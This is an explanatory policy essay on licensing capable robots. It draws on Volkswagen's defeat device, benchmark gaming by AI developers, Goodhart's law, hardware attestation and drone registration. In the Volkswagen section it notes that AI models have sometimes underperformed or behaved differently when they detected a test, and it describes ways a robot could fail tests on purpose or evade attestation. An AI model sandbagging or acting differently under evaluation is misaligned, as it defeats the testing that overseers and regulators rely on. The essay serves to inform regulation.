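California requires special permits for autonomous vehicles, which it defines as Level 3 or higher on the SAE scale, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). At Level 2, a person has to watch the road. Tesla sold its software to drivers as "Full Self-Driving" but told the California Department of Motor Vehicles in a letter that it was a Level 2 feature, according to Robohub's *California’s AV testing rules apply to Tesla’s FSD*.

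If the DMV had classed the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, including those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022). Tesla's ride-hailing service in California also operates under the type of permit limousine companies use, with an ordinary driver in the seat.

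Tesla's classification is defensible, because the SAE level depends on who watches the road, and here a person does. The Robohub article accepts that the software works as driver assistance but argues that the state's testing rules should still apply. But Tesla described the same product one way to the regulator and another way to buyers. In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and broke state law, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*.

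That decision dealt with the advertising and did not change the Level 3 boundary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 572* (2025) instead proposed requiring crash reports for driver-assistance systems. Under that requirement, a maker would gain less by choosing the lower level.

A robot maker could call its humanoid remote-controlled because an operator watches through the cameras, or call it a household appliance or a toy. British drone rules used to exempt "toys" from registration and the pilot test. The Civil Aviation Authority found that the definition confused both users and enforcement bodies, so it recommended exempting drones under 100 grams instead. An inspector can check a product's weight whatever the maker calls it, but makers can still design products to weigh just under the limit, as DJI has become very good at doing.

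### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their emission tests because their engine software could recognise a test. In the laboratory, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers, and nobody turns the steering wheel. When the software detected these conditions, it ran the exhaust cleaning at full strength. On the road it cut back the cleaning, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

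The official tests missed this for years. In 2013, engineers at West Virginia University measured emissions from three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both met the limit in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, met the limit in the laboratory and mostly stayed within it on the road.

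Volkswagen blamed technical problems and offered a software update. California officials tested the updated cars and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software, and the affair has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs.

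If a licensing test always took place in the same hall with the same cups and drawers, a robot could recognise it at least as easily as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. AI models have sometimes underperformed or behaved differently when they detected a test. Investigators could eventually find the instructions that controlled Volkswagen's engines. A neural network has no such line of code, so it would be much harder to prove that the maker intended the robot to behave differently during a test, or even knew that it did.

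### Ability that arrives later

DJI's Mini 3 Pro weighs less than 249 grams with its standard battery. DJI also sold a larger battery for longer flights, which raised the drone's weight to about 290 grams. An owner who bought both could, in a few seconds, turn an exempt drone into one that needed registration.

A robot could test below the threshold and then gain ability through software. A maker might sell a better planner as a paid update a month after the test, or run it on a server that the tested robot never contacted. An owner might connect the robot to a general-purpose model without telling anyone.

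Officials have already faced these problems with chips and computers. According to CSET, they count the combined performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so a company can't avoid the limit by using several weaker chips. Later upgrades are harder to control. A commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the operator of a computer below the supercomputer threshold could quietly add parts from other suppliers and exceed the threshold, while the seller's paperwork still described the smaller machine.

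Remote access was another gap, because in 2023 a Chinese company that couldn't import a restricted chip could still rent time on one from a foreign cloud provider. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the January 2026 rule makes safeguards on remote access a condition for the chips it covers. A similar export condition wouldn't cover a robot that gets its planner from abroad, because no export is involved.

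When Nvidia launched the A800, it promised that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit. Few robot makers could make that promise about cognitive ability, because most of it is in the software.

### Scores that are too good

Makers who need to reach a pass mark have the opposite aim, and the clearest examples come from AI models. A developer can train a model on the test questions, either deliberately or because the questions have spread across the web. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) measured this using new problems that closely matched a popular maths test. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems. Most of the best models did about as well on both tests, so they had probably learned the maths and not just the answers.

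A developer can also run many tests and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It found that a few large companies had tested many private versions of their models and published only the scores they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

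A maker can pass the threshold by chance alone if it tests many versions of a robot and picks the best score. Suppose it gives 27 versions 100 attempts each, and every version has a true success rate of 70 percent. The standard error is about 4.6 points, and the best of 27 results is on average about two standard errors above the true rate. The maker can therefore expect its best version to score about 79 percent and pass a mark of 75.

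The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer was free to submit more models. Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, which ranked second, while the public version ranked 32nd. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

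A robot maker could send a hand-adjusted machine to the test and sell ordinary ones. If the pass mark depends on several tests, it could send a different machine to each.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a little too strong, because a score can still carry some information after people start to game it.

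For robots, a test score $S$ can be written as

$$S = \theta + g + \varepsilon$$

where $\theta$ is the robot's ability, $g$ is the effect of gaming and $\varepsilon$ is chance. Before the law, nobody gains anything from a particular score, so $g$ is close to zero and the score follows ability fairly well. After the law, $g$ depends on how near the robot is to a threshold. A score of 59 might then come from an ability of 59, or from an ability of 69 and ten points of gaming.

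Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens:

- **Regressional:** choosing the highest score also selects for luck, as with the best of 27 tests.
- **Extremal:** a pattern that holds for ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes. Towel folding may be a fair sign of general skill until someone builds a robot that has practised nothing else.
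- **Causal:** two things normally go together, but changing one leaves the other alone. Fast chips usually exchange data quickly, yet Nvidia could slow the exchange without slowing the chip's calculations.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different aim exploits the measure, as Volkswagen did.

Goodhart's law also gives the authority an easy warning sign, because gamed scores bunch just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 and 20 models score between 58 and 62. Without gaming, about half should fall on each side of 60. Chance alone would put 18 or more of them below it only about once in 5,000 times. Such a result wouldn't show which makers had cheated, or whether they had instead built less able robots.

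### What the remedies cost

After the Volkswagen affair, the EU added road tests to its laboratory tests, starting with new car models in September 2017. Routes, traffic and weather vary, so a car's software has no fixed pattern to detect. Robot testers could likewise change the rooms, objects and tasks, and arrive without notice. The results would be harder to compare, because one robot might get an easier kitchen than another. Testers would need to run more trials to even this out. Makers would also find it harder to predict whether they needed a licence.

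Changing the tasks works much better for a pass mark than for a trigger threshold, because a robot can't fake skill at a task it has never seen but can deliberately fail any task. Testers can better counter deliberate failure by observing the robot in what looks like ordinary work.

Testers can also buy robots anonymously from shops and compare them with the one the maker submitted. This catches hand-adjusted samples, but testers must pay for the robots and run a second round of tests. With 140 attempts on each machine and scores near 60 percent, the shop's robot would have to score about 10 points higher before testers could be confident that it was better. With 1,000 attempts on each, about 4 points would be enough, but the tests would take seven times as long. Testers also can't use this method to detect an ability that the maker has not yet released.

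An anti-avoidance clause forbids the trick itself, but a vague exception to it can lead to years of legal dispute. American law banned "defeat devices", equipment that weakens emission controls in normal driving, so Volkswagen was liable even though its cars had passed the official tests. The EU had a similar ban, but with an exception for protecting the engine, which several carmakers used to justify reducing exhaust cleaning in cool weather. It took until July 2022 for the EU's highest court to reject a system that worked fully only between 15 and 33 °C.

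For robots, the clause could forbid any feature that lowers performance in a test but not in ordinary use. A broader ban on lowering a score "in order to avoid a licence" would be a mistake, because it would punish a maker that left out a powerful planner and sold a simpler robot as a result. The law could also treat advertising as evidence of what a robot can do. The 2023 chip rule partly depends on whether a company "designed or marketed" a chip for data centres. If a maker advertises that its robot can cook dinner, testers should test it on that task, though makers would presumably respond with vaguer advertisements.

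Graduated duties reduce what a maker gains by keeping a robot's score under any one limit. Suppose lawmakers replace the €200,000 licence at 60 with three steps at 50, 60 and 70, each adding about €67,000 in duties. At €20,000 a point, avoiding a step pays only for robots within about 3.3 points of it, compared with 10 points under the single limit. But there are three steps to avoid, so if scores are spread evenly, about as many makers as before would gain by avoiding one, though each would escape only a third of the duties.

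The chip rule has steps of this kind. The most powerful data-centre chips need a full licence, while an exporter of somewhat weaker ones to China only had to notify officials 25 days ahead and see whether they objected. Such steps make the rule more complex. One commenter complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 version, and that other companies would either break it unknowingly or turn away legitimate business to be safe. Officials disagreed but simplified some of the calculations.

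The most direct way to stop makers and owners from using later updates and remote servers to game the threshold is to score the highest ability a robot can reach in the best set-up its owner could obtain. This removes most of the benefit of submitting a weak version. But it requires skilled testers with plenty of time, and they can never be sure they have found the best set-up.

The definition of "reachable" needs a limit too. If it included any model an owner could connect, the planning score would depend more on the AI models available than on the robot. Nearly every humanoid with an open connection would get a similar score, and all of them might cross the threshold on the day an AI company released a better model. Lawmakers could count only software that the maker supplies, recommends or fails to block. Makers would then have a reason to lock their robots, which would stop owners from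 improving or repairing some of them. A locked robot's exemption would also last only until someone published a way around the lock.

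## How would unlicensed robots be found and stopped?

Authorities would probably catch most unlicensed robots through the companies that make, import and sell them, and few by inspecting robots in use. An inspector can read a robot's serial number but can't see its cognitive ability, so inspections need proof of which software is running. People who build their own robots, or who control them from another computer, can often get around such checks.

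### From factory to scrapyard

| Stage | What an inspector can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | Test reports and the software the maker installs | Software the maker will add later |
| Border | The body, the model number and the importer's name | Software the buyer will download |
| Sale | The label and the advertising | Whether the robot matches the one that testers examined |
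| Registration | The owner's name, the serial number and the declared software | Robots whose owners never register |
| Use | The body and whatever the robot is doing at the time | Which model controls it, or whether a person is steering it |
| Resale | The old and new owners, if they report the sale | Changes the first owner made |
| Accident | Injuries, damage and recordings | Anything the company or owner withholds |
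| Recall and scrapping | Which owners responded | Robots and parts that someone quietly reuses |

The factory is the best place to check, because one visit can cover thousands of identical robots. Once the robots leave the factory, inspectors have to find each one separately.

Robohub's *Why we need a robot registry* (2020) proposes licence plates for robots in public spaces, linked to a database of owners and operators. Someone knocked over by a delivery robot could then find out who was responsible. China's identity code serves a similar purpose. But a plate doesn't show what a robot can do, and a robot that is exempt because it predates the law looks just like an unlicensed one unless its owner has registered it too.

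### How a robot could prove what it is running

After a licensing test, the testers could run the robot's software, including its neural network, through a function that produces a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing even one number in the network produces a completely different hash. The authority would record the hash with the test result and sign the record with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key could check that the record was genuine.

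The signed record shows that testers examined a particular version, but not that the robot in front of the inspector is running it. Remote attestation fills that gap:

1. As the robot starts up, a security chip records the hash of each program before the program runs.
2. The inspector's phone sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together, with a secret key stored inside it.
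4. The phone checks the signature and looks up the hash in the authority's records.

The chip's reply can be written as

$$\sigma = \text{Sign}_k(h, n)$$

where $h$ is the hash, $n$ is the random number and $k$ is the chip's secret key. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't record a reply from the approved software and replay it later. Many laptops and phones already contain chips that can do this.

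If the hash matches, the inspector can look up the robot's score. If it doesn't, the robot is running untested software, which could be a far better planner or the approved software with one small correction.

A short practical test could help an inspector check whether a robot is running its registered version. Suppose that version can open an unfamiliar door only 2 percent of the time. It would succeed two or more times in five attempts in only about one in 260 tests, so an inspector who saw this result could be fairly sure that something else was controlling the robot. If the robot stopped succeeding once it was offline, the help was probably coming from outside. Failure would be much weaker evidence, because a robot can fail on purpose.

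### Where the proof fails

A home-built robot may have no security chip. The SO-101 arm from the RoboColosseum tests, for example, has an open design that anyone can print and assemble. Lawmakers could treat a missing reply as an offence, but that would criminalize hobbyists whose robots can barely do simple tasks such as picking up a sock.

An owner can download an openly available model and train it further on recordings from their own kitchen, which changes its hash. If thousands of owners did this, each would have a version missing from the authority's records. A robot that keeps learning by itself also ends up with an unrecorded version.

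The chip can also verify only the computer it is part of. An owner could leave the approved software running and send commands to the motors from a laptop or a foreign server. The server could have its own security chip, but its operator might refuse to take part in the checks. If a person is steering the robot by remote control, there is no model to verify.

Owners also have physical access to the robot, which makes tampering easier. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from modern server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone could also move an approved computer, including its chip, into a stronger body.

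Attestation should therefore work well for ordinary robots whose makers cooperate, but poorly against people determined to evade it. It may still cover most of the market if a few makers dominate. In the US, DJI drones account for more than 96 percent of drone operations, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. That figure counts only drones that broadcast their identity, so it misses those hardest to trace.

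### Checks at the border and in shops

Customs officers can't give every imported robot a test of 100 attempts. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, or some 12 million a day. That year, national authorities sent a record 4,137 alerts about dangerous products through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system, which mostly covers consumer goods. This figure doesn't show what share of products were dangerous, because more alerts can mean that officials looked harder.

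Customs could check each robot's paperwork and stop any model without a signed record. EU law already requires many products, including machinery, to have a business in the EU that authorities can hold to account. A dishonest seller can still copy another company's name or model number.

Labels can also be wrong. In early 2024, SkySafe, a company that sells drone-detection technology, examined drones from several makers. One from EXO was sold as having built-in Remote ID, the American identification signal for drones, but it sent no signal and had no serial number on its packaging, body or controller, according to ASDNews (2024). Inspectors could find mislabelled robots by buying them anonymously, as they would to catch hand-adjusted test samples.

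The US has also used radio approval to control imports. Drones need this approval because they contain transmitters. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission stopped giving new equipment authorisations to foreign-made drones, according to DroneXL (2026). A robot authority could ask radio regulators to withhold approval until a model had a test record. This would keep new models out of shops but wouldn't affect robots already in people's homes.

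### Drone registration and Remote ID

The American drone rules are probably the closest large-scale trial of registering machines that people use at home. Owners of drones over 250 grams pay $5 to register online. More than two million had done so by January 2021, according to the FAA's *Assessment of Aircraft Registration for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2021).

The FAA tracked compliance by counting registrations, but that count doesn't measure what share of owners obeyed the rule. It generally explained the requirements to people it found flying unregistered drones and saved fines for high-profile cases, such as flights that interfered with crewed aircraft.

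Since September 2023, most drones that need registration have also had to use Remote ID, though the FAA held off strict enforcement for another six months. The signal travels by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth and includes the location of the operator or take-off point. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study that the FAA funded, reports how many registrations listed the equipment in April 2025:

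| Type of registration | Total | Listed Remote ID equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 415,095 | 50% |
| Recreational | 456,169 | 31% |

These are the shares of drones whose owners had entered the equipment in the register, although McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, described them as the shares that were broadcasting. Some owners may have had the equipment without listing it, and others may have listed it without using it, so actual compliance could be higher or lower.

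Detection is also patchy. Sensors picked up drones reliably only within about a mile, so covering a city the size of Los Angeles would take at least 150 sensors. ASSURE found no combined national network of sensors. Walls would further shorten the range for robots indoors, and an inspector might have to stand at the front door to detect one.

Police also struggled to use drones' Remote ID signals. According to GAO's *Drones* (2024), most flights lasted less than 35 minutes, but officers who wanted the owner's name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who also worked on drug smuggling and usually replied within 48 hours. The local police forces that GAO contacted knew little about Remote ID.

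By January 2026, five years after issuing the Remote ID rule, the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations directly, GAO reported. FAA staff demonstrated an application for police in March 2026. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security estimated that it would finish its work towards a separate app by 31 August 2025. GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and still listed that recommendation as open while it awaited a reply.

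Even a clear signal from a drone doesn't show whether its flight is legal. In ASSURE's data, about 22 percent of flights went above 400 feet, the usual limit, but some of those pilots may have had permission or been flying near a tall building. A robot could also broadcast its number and software version, but an inspector would still need attestation to check that they were true.

The recordings were more useful for investigating incidents afterwards. ASSURE's researchers found that a small DJI drone had hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis in February 2024, at a height of about 658 feet. They could identify the model and retrace its flight, but not tell why it had hit the building.

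Registers also fill up with old entries. The US had recorded 1.07 million commercial drone registrations by 2025, but only 424,000 aircraft were still on the active register, according to figures in Unmanned Airspace. The rest had expired or been cancelled, and an expired entry doesn't show whether the drone has been thrown away or is still flying. Scrapyards should have to report the serial numbers of scrapped robots and destroy their security chips. Otherwise, someone could use a scrapped robot's identity for an unlicensed one.

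A robot register would also need better protection than the FAA's drone register. Government auditors found that the drone register lacked sufficient security controls, according to UAS Vision's *FAA Lacks Sufficient Security Controls and Contingency Planning for its DroneZone System*. A list of homes with care robots would help burglars find people who are old or ill.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

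The next day, Cruise showed officials a video that ended at the first stop and didn't tell them that the car had moved again, according to the California DMV's suspension order (2023). The department learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shared the material promptly. Later, a law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to play the full video without describing what it showed, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly.

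On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both the car's behaviour and the misrepresentation of safety information. Police could impound any car that Cruise operated under the suspended testing permit. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the suspension would stay in force in the meantime. Cruise kept its permit for testing with a safety driver.

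The suspension worked quickly once officials had the facts. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their software. But the department didn't have the full recording for ten days after that first meeting. A robot law could require makers to preserve all recordings from just before and after an accident and send them to the authority within, say, 24 hours. Recordings from robots that work in bedrooms and bathrooms would need strict limits on who could watch them.

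Cruise was also an easy target for regulators, because it had valuable permits to lose and its cars drove on public streets. Someone who keeps an unlicensed humanoid at home has no permit for regulators to suspend, and a neighbour may never see the robot.

### When evasion pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people weigh what they gain from breaking a law against the punishment they can expect. For an owner who cares only about money, evading a licence pays if

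$$B > pF$$

where $B$ is the saving, $p$ is the chance of detection and $F$ is the penalty. If a licence costs $2,000 and the chance of detection is 2 percent, the penalty must exceed

$$F = \frac{2{,}000}{0.02} = \$100{,}000$$

A fine that large would be hard to justify for a household with a $20,000 robot, and many owners couldn't pay it. If the chance of detection rose to 20 percent, a penalty just above $10,000 would be enough. Seizing the robot would count towards the penalty, because the owner would lose its value.

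The chance in the formula is the chance that inspectors both find an unlicensed robot and prove the case. If they find 2 percent of unlicensed robots but can prove only half of those cases, the chance is 1 percent and the penalty has to exceed $200,000. In a 2013 review of research on crime, Daniel Nagin concluded that the certainty of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment, which is another reason to spend money on detection before raising fines.

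The calculation is very different for makers. Suppose a maker sells 500 unlicensed robots and saves $2,000 on each, or $1 million in total. If each robot has an independent 2 percent chance of detection, the chance that inspectors find at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{500} \approx 99.996\%$$

A fine slightly above $1 million would therefore remove the profit, as long as discovering one robot exposed the whole batch. This is the strongest practical argument for holding the maker responsible.

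People don't always calculate like this. For years, the maximum civil fine for flying an unregistered drone was $27,500, so paying the $5 registration fee made financial sense if the chance of paying that fine was more than 1 in 5,500. The FAA rarely seems to have fined people just for failing to register, yet many registered anyway. It probably helps that registering is cheap and easy, but a $2,000 licence would give owners a much stronger reason to avoid getting one.

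### Who should be liable?

Each party should be liable for what it can control:

| Party | What it should have to do |
|---|---|
| Maker | Get the model tested and licensed, control updates and report accidents |
| Importer | Check the test record, and take on the maker's duties if the maker is out of reach |
| Operator, such as a care home | Use the robot only for permitted tasks and keep records |
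| Owner | Register the robot, report its sale and not install untested software |

An ordinary owner can't tell whether a robot scores 55 or 65. If the maker lied about the score, it would be unfair to fine the owner, though the owner might still have to stop using the robot after a warning. An owner who replaces the approved model with a more capable one is responsible for that change and should be penalized.

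The hardest cases are robots that people order directly from abroad. If the seller has no local office, the buyer is in effect the importer, but few buyers would know what a test record was. Lawmakers could require online marketplaces to check for a test record before listing a robot. A marketplace handles thousands of sales, so, like a maker, it would have a high chance of getting caught if it skipped the check.

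### Turning off a care robot

Seizing an unlicensed warehouse robot costs its owner money, but seizing a robot that a disabled person needs to get out of bed could leave them stuck there. A remote shutdown could be worse, because a humanoid that lost power while holding someone might fall on them.

People have already lost robots this way for business reasons. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was running out of money and that Moxie, its $800 companion robot for children, would stop working when the company's servers closed. The company later released software that let owners keep using the robot by running it from a computer at home. Under a licensing scheme, this would have moved the robots onto software that the authority couldn't control.

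An authority could allow unlicensed robots to keep operating under supervision, as the Cruise suspension did. A care robot without a licence might go on fetching meals but lift its owner only with a trained carer present. The authority would remove the robot once replacement care was in place. If the robot were about to hurt someone, it should immediately and safely put down anyone it was holding, then stand still.

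Remote shutdown also creates a security risk. If one secret code can stop every robot of a model, anyone who steals it can stop them all. It would be safer to switch off particular functions on particular robots, and to require approval from both the maker and the authority.

### Different limits in different countries

Suppose one country requires a licence for robots that score 60 points or more, and its neighbour only for those that score 75 or more. A robot that scores 70 can be sold in the neighbouring country without a licence. If a buyer in the stricter country saves $1,700 after paying $300 to bring it across the border, and the chance of detection is 2 percent, the penalty would have to exceed $85,000 to make this unprofitable.

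The two countries could accept the same test result and still keep their own limits. The maker would pay for one test, and customs officers in the stricter country could see from the signed record of the result that the robot needed a licence. This would work only if both countries used the same tasks and test harness. They would also need to share news of recalls and suspensions, or a maker could sell robots in one country after losing its licence in the other.

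Software can cross a border without passing through customs. A buyer could legally import a humanoid that scores 45, then download a model from abroad that raises its score to 80. The stricter country could require makers to block untested models, but for an open robot it would have to find the owner.
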